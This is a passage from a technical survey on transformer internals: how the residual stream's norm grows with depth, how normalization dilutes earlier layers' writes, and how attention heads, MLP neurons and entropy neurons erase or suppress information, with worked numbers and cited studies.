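The tests support larger effective weights as an explanation more strongly for attention than for the MLPs. For attention, the growth rates match, but the sizes differ by a factor of five. For the MLPs, the match begins at layer 30, although the stream starts growing exponentially around layer 5. The rising fraction of active neurons may explain some of the earlier growth, but it stops rising exponentially after about layer 20, so neither result explains the growth of the MLP writes between layers 20 and 30. All the tests used one model.

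### Weight decay and normalization gains

Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalizes large weights, so if later layers do have larger weights, they grew in spite of it. Csordás and colleagues expect weight decay to discourage later layers from growing their weights to keep up with the stream. In the Llama 3.1 models, writes grow more slowly than the stream, which fits this expectation, but Csordás and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without weight decay.

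Weight decay does not entirely prevent growth. Kim and colleagues used a weight decay coefficient of 0.033 and still observed exponential growth. The 2023 measurements also included Meta's OPT models, which were trained with a coefficient of 0.1. The researchers did not know whether GPT-2's training used weight decay.

A layer may avoid the weight decay penalty by increasing γ, the gain of its normalization step, which training setups often exempt from decay. The weights that read the stream act on γ ⊙ h/RMS(h), so doubling γ and halving those weights leaves the sublayer's output unchanged but lowers the penalty if γ is exempt. A later layer can therefore produce longer writes than an earlier layer without larger weight matrices.

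For this reason, the norm of a weight matrix means little without the gain. The 2023 researchers folded the gains into the neighbouring weights before measuring them, so the growth they found in the OV matrices could come from the gains, the original matrices or both.

Figliolia and Millidge argue that a pre-norm layer can produce longer writes only by enlarging its weights, which weight decay penalizes. They discuss the exemption of gains from this penalty, but only for designs that normalize a sublayer's output. Pre-norm models usually have gains on the input, and these can also lengthen the writes. Franke and colleagues consider the input gains the likely source of the larger writes because regularization limits the weights.

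The survey in *LayerRoPE* of 16 released models from nine families supports this view. The gains tend to grow with depth, most clearly in the normalization before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, the average and upper percentiles of these MLP gains rise at almost every layer, and about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same upward path. The growth is therefore close to multiplying the whole input by a single number at each layer, as we would expect if the gains set the overall length of the writes.

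The effect of a larger gain depends on the sublayer. In an MLP with ReLU activations and negligible biases, multiplying the input by k multiplies the write by k. The Llama models use gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input, so the same change multiplies the write by roughly k². For writes to lengthen by 4.5% per layer, the gains would then need to grow by only about 2.2%. In attention, the gain also affects the scores that determine where a head attends. A larger gain sharpens the attention pattern unless other weights compensate, which may be why the trend is clearer before the MLP.

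*LayerRoPE* instead interprets the pattern as a code that gives each layer its depth. The same gains could serve both purposes, but the survey shows only that gains rise with depth in trained models. A direct test would be to train a pre-norm model with all its gains fixed at 1 and see whether the stream still grows exponentially.

Weight decay may also promote growth in some parts of the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay. That growth happens over training and in a few coordinates, so it doesn't show how weight decay affects the norm across layers.

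### What the theorems prove

Xiong and colleagues' linear bound on the squared norm applies only at initialization. Two analyses from 2025 were meant to go beyond this bound, but both are weaker than "exponential growth" suggests.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that the output variance of pre-norm transformers grows exponentially with depth. However, its lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential, and calls it sub-exponential. The lemma also assumes that the streams and weights at every layer are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Trained models need not meet these assumptions, and the partly aligned writes in GPT2-XL suggest that this model does not.

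The lemma's own formula is more specific than its bounds. Up to a constant, it gives the variance σ² as a product in which layer k contributes the factor 1 + 1/σₖ. As a step from one layer to the next, this is

σₖ₊₁² = σₖ² + σₖ

When σ is large, each step increases it by about 1/2. The standard deviation and the norm therefore grow linearly with depth, and the variance grows quadratically. Under these assumptions, growth is faster than at initialization but never becomes exponential, because the factor 1 + 1/σₖ approaches 1 as σₖ grows.

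*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* studies optimal solutions of the training problem instead of random weights. It proves that without weight decay, pre-norm transformers have optimal solutions with arbitrarily large writes. The training loss depends on the model's final output and includes no penalty for the size of the writes, so nothing limits them. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a solution, or that the size of the writes grows exponentially from layer to layer.

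With weight decay, the paper proves an upper bound. For a model with D layers and n token positions, the mean absolute value of the coordinates in the final stream is at most

(1 + C)ᴰ · ‖X₀‖ / √(nd)

where X₀ contains the embeddings of all positions and C depends on the strength of the weight decay. The bound is exponential in D, but the actual growth may be much smaller. If C were 0.5, for example, the bound would allow growth by a factor of about 280 million over 48 layers, and a stream that did not grow at all would satisfy it too. The theorem leaves room for exponential growth under weight decay without proving that it occurs.

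A more elementary bound shows what sustained exponential growth requires. Because normalization confines a sublayer's input to a fixed ellipsoid, each layer has some maximum write length Mₗ, which depends on its weights and gains. The norm after L layers is then at most

‖h₀‖ + M₁ + M₂ + … + M_L

If every layer had the same maximum, this sum would grow only linearly. Exponential growth can continue as networks get deeper only if later layers have weights or gains that allow increasingly long writes. Over a few dozen layers, though, the writes could grow exponentially while staying below a common maximum, for instance because the number of features rises. So for a model as shallow as GPT2-XL, the bound alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

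## How normalization shrinks the share of earlier writes

Let u be a vector that an early layer wrote, and hₘ the stream after layer m, which contains u along with everything written before and since. A component in the next layer has input weights w. If we fold the gain of its normalization step into those weights, as w̃ = γ ⊙ w, the part of its read that comes from u is

√d · (w̃ · u)/‖hₘ‖

This is the projection of u onto the input weights, divided by the norm of the stream at that layer. The factor √d comes from RMSNorm and is the same everywhere. We can split the projection into lengths and an angle:

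√d · ‖w̃‖ · cos(w̃, u) · ‖u‖/‖hₘ‖

The last factor is the share of u. The other factors depend only on the component's weights and the direction of u. If two components at different depths have the same w̃, their reads of u therefore differ only because the share of u has changed. LayerNorm gives the same result once we subtract from u and hₘ the mean of each vector's coordinates.

Between layers l and m, the share of u changes by the factor

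(‖u‖/‖hₘ‖) / (‖u‖/‖hₗ‖) = ‖hₗ‖/‖hₘ‖

The length of u cancels, so all the writes present at layer l lose the same fraction of their share.

The formula treats the norm of the stream as fixed, but deleting u would also change the norm, and so change how strongly a component reads everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters at the output of GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's effect on the logit of the correct token in two ways: by removing the head's write from the final stream and normalizing again, and by projecting the write onto the unembedding with the original divisor. The two estimates differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect. The share therefore measures how much of u a component reads, but does not show how the model would behave without u.

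### Worked numbers

GPT2-XL's residual stream norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, so a write present at layer 5 keeps 95.7% of its share at each layer. Its share falls to half the original by about layer 21, a quarter by about layer 37, and about a fifth by layer 41.

For comparison, suppose that the embedding and all the writes have the same length and are at right angles, with one write per layer. The stream contains 6 such vectors after layer 5 and 42 after layer 41, so the layer-5 write keeps √(6/42), or 38%, of its layer-5 share. At layer 21, it has 52%, hardly more than the 49% in GPT2-XL. The difference comes from the later layers, where equal writes lengthen the stream by less and less. The share would not fall to a fifth of its layer-5 value until layer 149.

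A write's share of the stream shrinks as the stream's norm grows. If a stream has norm 100 and an MLP in the first layer adds a write of norm 5, the write's share is about 5%. After 30 layers of growth at 5% per layer, the stream's norm is about 432 and the write's share is about 1.2%.

The effect of a smaller share depends on the component that reads it. An MLP neuron adds a bias to its read, and normalization does not rescale this bias. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and gets 1.5 from an early write, with nothing else in the stream along its input weights. Its activation function receives 0.5. If the write's share were halved, the neuron would get 0.75 from it and the activation function would receive −0.25, so a ReLU would output zero.

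Attention scores can fall faster than the share because a head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a read at one position with a read at the other. If both reads come from layer-5 writes and each write has shrunk to a fifth of its original share, their contribution to the score is about 4% of what it would have been at layer 5. This assumes the head's weights are the same at both depths, but a layer-41 head could compensate with larger weights.

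### Two meanings of dilution

The write of norm 5 lost most of its share as the stream's norm grew from 100 to 432, but we can't tell from these norms whether the later writes were much larger than it. The 30 layers make 60 writes. If all of them pointed along the stream, they would need an average norm of only 5.5, close to that of the early write. If all were at right angles to the stream and of equal length, each would need a norm of about 54, roughly ten times that of the early write.

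Papers differ on which writes dilution affects. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) focuses on features from early layers, which it argues become hard for later layers to retrieve. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues on the Kimi team, 2026) applies the term "dilution" to every layer's contribution.

Dilution can mean that larger late writes outweigh the early ones, or that every write, including the latest, becomes a small part of the sum. Which of these happens depends on whether later layers make larger writes as the stream's norm grows. Li and colleagues argue in the SiameseNorm paper that deep layers must learn increasingly large writes to keep their relative contribution, and that this is difficult. If the layers fail to do so, their writes have little effect.

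The table compares three growth regimes, with one write per layer at right angles to the stream. In the first two rows, the embedding has length 1.

| Length of the writes | Growth of the norm, layers 5 to 41 | Share of layer-5 write at layer 5 | Share of layer-5 write at layer 41 | Share of layer-41 write at layer 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, equal to 1 | 2.6 | 41% | 15% | 15% |
| Proportional to √l | 7.3 | 56% | 8% | 22% |
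| Exponential, 4.5% per layer | 4.9 | 29% | 6% | 29% |

When all writes have the same length, the early write loses most of its share because more writes are added. At layer 41, it is as long as the newest write, and both have a small share of a sum of 42 vectors. With exponential growth, each new write enters the stream with a 29% share at any depth, and the layer-41 write is 4.9 times as long as the layer-5 write. When the writes grow as √l, both kinds of dilution occur, because late writes are longer than early ones but enter with a smaller share than early writes did.

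If the norm grows as lᵖ and the writes are at right angles to the stream, the length of the writes scales as l^(p − 1/2), and a new write's share is about √(2p/l). This starting share falls as l increases under any such power law. Late writes are longer than early ones only if p is greater than 1/2.

So a growing norm alone does not show that late writes are longer than early ones. The norm also grows when all writes are equally long, and even growth faster than √l could come from such writes if they partly point along the stream. The amount of growth does not show how much longer late writes are, either. The norm grows more in the second row of the table than in the third, yet the late write in the second row is only 2.9 times as long as the early one. To find out which kind of dilution a model has, we need to measure the lengths of the writes.

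Those measurements suggest different answers for GPT2-XL and the Llama 3.1 models. In GPT2-XL, the writes grow about as fast as the stream through most of the network, so late writes are several times as long as early ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the writes also grow, but more slowly than the stream after the middle of the network, so its late layers resemble the middle row of the table more than the last row.

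Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much each later layer's write changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes far more than skipping one in the second half, although late layers mattered about as much for the model's output. If late writes had made the early ones too small a share of the residual stream to matter, we might expect the opposite. But an early layer can also affect late layers through the layers in between, so a large effect doesn't prove that a late layer reads the early write directly.

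A second experiment removed this indirect route by subtracting a layer's write from the input of one later layer, leaving the layers in between unchanged. The direct effect was strong for only some pairs of layers, and these were not always close together. Some writes therefore affect distant layers directly, even though the stream has grown by then.

### The ResiDual theorem

As new writes become small relative to the stream, they also change its direction less. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for pre-norm transformers in *ResiDual*. They assumed that the writes are independent random vectors whose coordinates are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance σ² at every sublayer. The stream entering sublayer k is then a sum of k − 1 writes, and normalization divides it by σ√(k − 1), the standard deviation of its coordinates.

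After one more write, the divisor is σ√k. Each coordinate of the normalized stream then changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance

ωₖ² = 2/(√k · (√(k − 1) + √k))

For large k, this is close to 1/k, so the typical change per coordinate falls as 1/√k. Under the same assumptions, the cosine of the angle between the streams before and after sublayer k is about √((k − 1)/k), so the stream turns by about 45° at the second sublayer, 18° at the tenth and 6° at the hundredth.

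Xie and colleagues conclude that later layers receive nearly the same input and "cannot further refine the representations". The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The angle by which each layer turns the stream goes to zero with depth, but the turns add up. The stream after 2k writes is at 45° to the stream after k writes, whether k is 10 or 1,000, so the second half of the network still changes the representation considerably.

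The theorem also assumes that writes have a constant expected length, as in the first row of the table. With one such write per layer, the stream turns by 22° at layer 6 and by 9° at layer 41. The turns shrink because the writes do not grow with the stream, so the theorem describes models in which every write becomes a small part of the sum. If the writes grow as fast as an exponentially growing stream, the turns need not shrink. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, writes at right angles to the stream turn it by about 17° at every layer.

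In *Mix-LN*, Li, Yin and Liu (2024) measured the angle between the inputs to neighbouring layers in a trained model, Llama 2 7B, using 256,000 tokens of web text. The angle falls gradually with depth and is extremely small between layers 20 and 30 of 32. Removing one of these layers barely lowers accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalization was placed. The turns became smaller with depth in the pre-norm model and larger in the post-norm model. This is good evidence that normalization placement affects the turns, at least in small models. It doesn't confirm the 1/√k rate, which assumes that writes are independent and equally long.

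### What dilution leaves unchanged

We can separate the stream at layer m into the stream at an earlier layer l and the sum N of everything written since:

hₘ/‖hₘ‖ = (‖hₗ‖/‖hₘ‖) · hₗ/‖hₗ‖ + N/‖hₘ‖

Normalization scales the entire old stream down by a single number, so each old write keeps its direction and the angles between old writes don't change. In GPT2-XL, the layer-41 stream still contains the layer-5 stream, at about a fifth of its former relative size.

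Normalization scales all earlier writes by the same factor, so the ratios of their lengths don't change. If the write of layer 10 is 1.25 times as long as the write of layer 5, it's still 1.25 times as long at layer 41, after both have lost most of their share. *Depth Memory* (2026) contrasts this equal weighting with designs in which each layer assigns its own weights to the earlier writes. A component in a pre-norm model can favour some old writes over others only through the directions of its input weights.

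An early layer might write both the current token's identity and a temporary result that no later component needs. As the residual stream's norm grows, normalization shrinks both by the same factor, so a later layer would have to write the token's identity again to keep it at full strength.

Dilution is also reversible. If the norm of the stream halves, the share of every write that has not been cancelled doubles, so those writes become easier to read without any layer writing them again. This can happen in the EleutherAI models whose norm falls over part of the network.

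### Differences between tokens

Normalization divides the stream at each token position by the norm at that position, so the same write can lose more of its share at one position than at another. A write of norm 10 has a share of 10% in a stream of norm 100 and 5% in a stream of norm 200. A layer therefore has no single dilution factor, and an average over positions may not describe any particular token well.

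These differences can carry over from one position to another. An attention head reads the normalized stream at the source position, so what it copies depends on the norm there, not on the norm at the destination. If the attention pattern is the same, a feature with half the share at the source arrives as a write half as long. Later writes at the destination then dilute it.

An experiment by Baroni and colleagues suggests that the GPT-2 models don't depend much on differences in the divisor between tokens. They replaced the division in each LayerNorm with division by a fixed number, the average standard deviation over tokens at that point, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. A token with an unusually long stream then no longer has a larger divisor. The fixed numbers still differ from layer to layer, so an early write can count for less at late layers. On a filtered set of texts,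 the modified models, which had between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, had a prediction loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm.

The original models may still have responded to differences in norm, despite the small loss. Removing all the LayerNorms at once broke the models, so they needed the gradual fine-tuning to adapt. The training also penalized differences between the tokens' standard deviations at the end of the network.

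### Lengthening the stream to lower confidence

Some neurons rely on the way a new write shrinks everything else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP layer. Earlier work had found that these neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. This was puzzling because weight decay should shrink large weights that do nothing useful.

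In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their writes lengthen the stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the rest of the stream shrinks. All the differences between logits shrink by the same factor, which spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens without changing their ranking.

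For example, suppose the final stream has norm 100 and the top token's logit is 4 higher than the runner-up's, so the softmax makes the top token e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. An entropy neuron now adds a write of norm 75 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The norm rises to 125, so normalization reduces the difference between the logits to 3.2. The top token is still the most likely, but only about 25 times as likely as the runner-up.

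Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average value, once letting the final LayerNorm's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They found similar neurons in larger models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

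Entropy neurons appear to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. When a passage repeats earlier text, GPT-2 small becomes very confident about the next token. On repeated 100-token sequences, limiting one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong, but slightly increased the loss when the model was right.

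In one of two 2025 follow-ups to this work, Baroni and colleagues found that the entropy neurons are inactive in their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, as expected if the neurons work by changing the divisor. Their largest such model was also extremely overconfident on a few sequences of unfiltered text, which raised its average loss on that text to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The loss of a mechanism that limits confidence could contribute to such errors, but the smaller models without LayerNorm did not have this problem.

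*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The neurons were largely the same in both and had similar weights, so they could not explain why the models' confidence differed.

An entropy neuron's write dilutes the other contents of the stream, just as norm growth across layers does. The neuron doesn't need to target any particular earlier write, because its function is to shrink all the logits together.

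## How a later layer can erase an earlier write

To erase a write v, a later component has to read v and add −v to the stream. Normalization complicates this because the component receives v/s, where s = RMS(h) is the scale of the whole stream at that position, but its output is added to the unnormalized stream. To output −v, the component would have to multiply v/s by −s, and the normalized input doesn't contain s.

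### Predicting the scale

Suppose the component's weights multiply whatever it reads along v by −k. The component then writes

−(k/s) · v

and what remains of v in the stream is

(1 − k/s) · v

Nothing remains of v if k = s. But the weights fix k, while s differs from token to token, so the weights have to contain a prediction of s. If k is 2 and s is 2.5 at some position, the component removes 80% of v. If s is 1.6, it overshoots and leaves −25% of v. The remainder is larger in magnitude than the original write only where s is less than half of k.

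The growth of the stream with depth does not make its scale harder to predict, because each layer has its own weights and training can fit k to the average scale at that layer. Later layers only need a larger k. In GPT2-XL, a component in layer 41 needs a k about 4.9 times as large as one in layer 5. The prediction errors come from differences in scale between tokens at the same depth.

The researchers who measured GPT2-XL's norms in 2023 thought that a model would find it hard to predict the scale accurately. However, even inaccurate erasure removes most of a write. If k is 10% too large or too small, one layer still removes 90% of v. For dilution to shrink the share of v to a tenth, the norm has to grow tenfold, and at a growth factor of 1.045 per layer this takes

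ln 10 / ln 1.045 ≈ 52 layers

which is more than the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. The table gives the same comparison for other errors.

| Error in the predicted scale | Part of v that remains | Layers of dilution at 1.045 for the same reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 25% | 25% | 31 |
| 10% | 10% | 52 |
| 5% | 5% | 68 |
| 1% | 1% | 105 |

These figures are simple arithmetic, not measurements of real erasing components. They also assume that the scale is the only source of error.

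When components in successive layers erase the same write, a later one can correct errors left by an earlier one. If each leaves 30% of the write it receives, two in succession leave 9%. Heads in the same layer can't correct each other's errors this way because they all read the same stream, so their values of k have to add up to the right total.

Some writes are easier to cancel. If v is the same vector at every position in every text, a later layer can remove it with an output bias of −v, which works at any scale because the layer doesn't need to read v from the stream. Cancelling is also easier at positions where the stream never varies, because the scale there is fixed. This may explain the falling norms at position 0 described earlier.

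### Interference from other features

A second source of error is that the component reads more than v. Models probably represent more features than the stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Let R be everything in the stream except v, and let v̂ be v rescaled to length 1. The read along v is then

(‖v‖ + v̂ · R)/s

The term v̂ · R is interference. If R points in a random direction in a d-dimensional stream, the interference typically has size ‖R‖/√d.

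GPT2-XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, so √d is 40. For a write of norm 5 in a stream of norm 100, the interference is about 2.5, half the size of the write. If the stream then grows to a norm of 432, as in the earlier example, the interference rises to about 10.8, about twice the size of the write. A component that reads the stream to erase the write at this point responds mostly to other features. Dilution therefore makes erasure harder, and a model that erases a write should do so soon after the write has served its purpose.

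Interference matters less if the component only has to clear the direction for reuse, because it can then subtract everything along v̂, whatever the source. Other features lose their overlap with v̂, which is negligible for a single direction out of 1,600. But one attention head in GPT2-XL can clear up to 64 directions, and clearing all 64 would remove on average 4% of the squared length of a feature in a random direction.

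Dilution has neither problem, since a layer can lengthen the stream without reading v.

### Heads that erase another head's write

The clearest known case of active erasure is in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 samples of its training data, a mix of web text and Python code, and tracked the projection ratio between the residual stream and each component's output.

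The output of head L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) stood out. Its projection ratio stayed close to 1 from the time the head wrote it through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently write against L0H2's output, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of it.

In the middle half of cases, the six heads removed between 70% and 113% of L0H2's output, so they often overshoot. This variation could come from an imperfectly predicted scale, interference, or changes in where the heads attend, and the study doesn't separate these causes. Even a 70% removal is equivalent to about 27 layers of dilution at GPT2-XL's growth rate.

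Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads respond to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the stream that the heads use to compute their values. The heads' attention patterns did not change. Cutting this direct path raised the projection ratio after the sublayer from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the direct path. With the path cut, the ratio fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output.

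Dilution could not have produced this result, because with dilution the projection ratio would have stayed near 1 and cutting the direct path would have made no difference.

L0H2's output may be unusually easy to erase, though. When Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution to the logits in their test prompts hardly changed, so much of its output may be the same in every context. They also studied only one head in one small model, and leave open whether other components and larger models behave the same way.

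### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small, L10H7, that suppresses certain predictions made by earlier components. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. L10H7, which is in the second-to-last layer, then attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

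The head uses the prediction of "love" in the current stream only to decide where to attend. It writes information from the position of the earlier "love". It therefore doesn't turn v/s into −v, as the erasing heads in GELU-4L do, and doesn't need an exact estimate of the scale. A stronger prediction draws more attention and therefore more suppression, but the suppression need not cancel the prediction. In one task where the copied word is the right answer, this head and a similar one in the last layer write against that word without changing the model's top prediction.

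The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues computed what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also found that when the stream predicts a given token, the head attends most to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the original model using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions on web text. This supports copy suppression as the head's main role, although they could not explain exactly when and how strongly it occurs.

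Dilution alone could not suppress a copied word in this way. It reduces the contributions of all earlier writes to the logits by the same factor, so it can't lower the logit of "love" without also weakening the other predictions those layers made.

Other models provide less evidence. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose attention best fits the pattern are among the three that write most strongly against the right answer in the same task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models. They did not work out the mechanism in either GPT-2 medium or Pythia.

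### Self-repair and the final normalization

If a later component erases an earlier write, deleting the write should also stop the erasure. The model's output then changes less than the size of the deleted write would suggest. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. The task in which L10H7 opposes the right answer uses sentences about two people, such as John and Mary, that stop just before naming the person Mary gave something to. The right continuation is "John". When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three heads that mainly copy "John" to the output, the two suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

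Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text in several model families by replacing the output of one attention head at a time with its output on an unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but its size varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head's original output.

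Part of the compensation came from MLP neurons that normally write in the opposite direction to the head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed. A small number of neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, but which neurons these are varies by prompt. A search for only those neurons that always erase a certain head's output could therefore miss them.

Dilution can also cause self-repair without any erasure. Deleting a write usually lowers the divisor of the final normalization, so everything else in the residual stream has a larger effect on the logits. If the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one and the correct token has a logit of 15, this alone adds 0.3 to the logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

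One experiment isolated the divisor's effect on self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model, a layer's attention and MLP sublayers work in parallel, so no later component can compensate for a change to a last-layer head. For one such head, the researchers examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct prediction. Replacing the head's output reduced the final divisor on 91% of those tokens. Self-repair is therefore evidence of erasure only if researchers hold the divisors fixed or identify which components changed their writes.

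### Neurons with opposed weights

Elhage and colleagues had pointed to MLP neurons with opposed input and output weights as possible erasers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, searched for such neurons in 12 newer models, including several from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the normalized stream z twice and writes

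φ(g · z) · (u · z) · d

Here g, u and d are the neuron's gate, input and output weights. The function φ is SiLU or GELU, both of which are close to their input when it is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. If d points against u, a neuron with an open gate (a positive g · z) reduces the component it reads along u, which Gerstner and Schütze call depletion. If d points along u, the neuron strengthens that component, which they call enrichment.

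In all 12 models, the median cosine between u and d is positive in the early layers and negative in the final ones. Most strongly opposed neurons are in the last few layers, though some models also have many in the layers just before those. In GPT-2 they are mostly in the early layers, so its MLPs are a poor guide to where erasure might happen in newer models.

Gerstner and Schütze worked mainly from the weights and did not disable any neurons. Weights alone can't establish erasure, partly because SiLU and GELU are slightly negative for moderately negative inputs, so a neuron's effect reverses when its gate is weakly negative. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B writes against "again" when its activation is strongly positive. But after "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate is weakly negative and it promotes "again" instead.

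*Neurons in Large Language Models (2023)* reports more direct signs of erasure in Meta's OPT models. Some neurons in these models respond to specific tokens, promote likely continuations and suppress the token that activated them. The paper contrasts this with the possibility that later updates merely leave the current token "buried", which would be dilution. Larger OPT models have more of these neurons.

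Dilution doesn't require neurons with opposed weights, so it can't explain why models learn them. Gerstner and Schütze did not track the size of any write through the layers, so dilution could still be the main reason a particular early write becomes hard to read.

### Layers that write against the stream

Whole layers also appear to write against the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between what a layer adds and the stream is mostly negative before the middle of the network and positive after it. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as adding new ones.

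They give two caveats to this interpretation. First, if features overlap (superposition), the intuition about erasing and strengthening may not carry over to real models. Second, a layer may do several things at once, in which case new features do not show up in the cosine.

A layer's erasing and strengthening can cancel out in this measure. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream was (3, 4) and v was (3, 0). A layer that writes (−3, 2.25) erases v completely and strengthens the rest of the stream, but the cosine between its write and the stream is zero because their dot product is −9 + 9 = 0.

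Dilution by writes at right angles to the stream would give cosines near zero, so it can't explain a long run of negative ones. But neither the cosines nor the falling norms in some models show which earlier write the layers cancel, or whether the layers' output depends on that write.

Two later papers look at pairs of neighbouring layers instead. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other (2026)* found that a layer's output tends to oppose what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The paper hypothesises, but does not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones.

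Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) offer a less selective explanation in *Closed Gates Leak*. They ran each MLP once on its normal input and once with the previous layer's write removed. They define damping as how much less the MLP writes in the direction of that earlier write when it is present. The earlier write shrinks if the damping exceeds what the next layer would write in that direction without it.

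In five of the ten gated models tested, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the next layer removed an average of 14% to 24% of the previous layer's write. In four others it removed 1% to 5%, and in the tenth model it added to the write.

The damping comes mainly from neurons with closed gates, meaning that g · z is zero or negative. Suppose a neuron's output weights point along its input weights, and u · z is 1. If g · z is 3, SiLU returns about 2.86, and the neuron adds to the direction it read. If g · z is −1, SiLU returns about −0.27, and the neuron subtracts a small amount of that direction. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of the gates are closed. Each of these neurons removes little, but together they shrink the average direction in the stream by 15% to 46% per MLP.

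The MLPs' damping is a general contraction rather than a removal of particular features. If layers were removing particular features, we would expect them to damp the previous layer's write more than other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLPs damped it slightly less than they damped the same layer's write at another token. In nine of the ten models, after the researchers removed components common to all tokens, the damping was also within 9% of that for a random direction. The damping does vary between directions, and the MLPs amplify a fifth to a third of them.

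They also tested the cause by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting the negative part of its activation function to zero. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' writes rose from −0.18 to 0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a control model trained on the same data without the change. Llama-3.2-1B responded similarly. Both modified models predicted text less well than their controls, so the contraction may be useful, or the models may have needed more training to adapt.

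This contraction is a form of erasure rather than dilution, because the MLP subtracts part of each write from the unnormalized stream. But it is nearly as indiscriminate as dilution, and like the erasing component at the start of this section, it weakens as the stream grows. If the stream's norm doubles and the weights stay the same, the MLP removes half as large a fraction of each write.

This kind of contraction might explain some of the negative cosines in Llama 3.1 70B, which also has gated MLPs, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not test that model. The largest model they measured, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was not among the ten and did not damp the previous layer's write. Their results for older designs are mixed. GPT-2's MLPs also damp the previous layer's write, but its layers add more in that write's direction than they remove, so the write grows. This fits the earlier inference that writes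 in GPT2-XL partly reinforce the stream.

### Token erasure

Information can also disappear from the stream even when no opposing write has been measured. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies words and names that a model splits into several tokens. For example, Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and has to combine these pieces to represent the word.

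They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the stream through one set of weights, to recover nearby tokens from the stream in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each layer and relative position had its own probe, so one probe might predict the current token from the layer-5 stream and another might predict the token before it.

At most positions, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell gradually with depth. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, it fell sharply in the early layers. The first and middle tokens did not show this sharp drop, and neither did single-token names. For single-token names, the probes could still recover the preceding token almost every time. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

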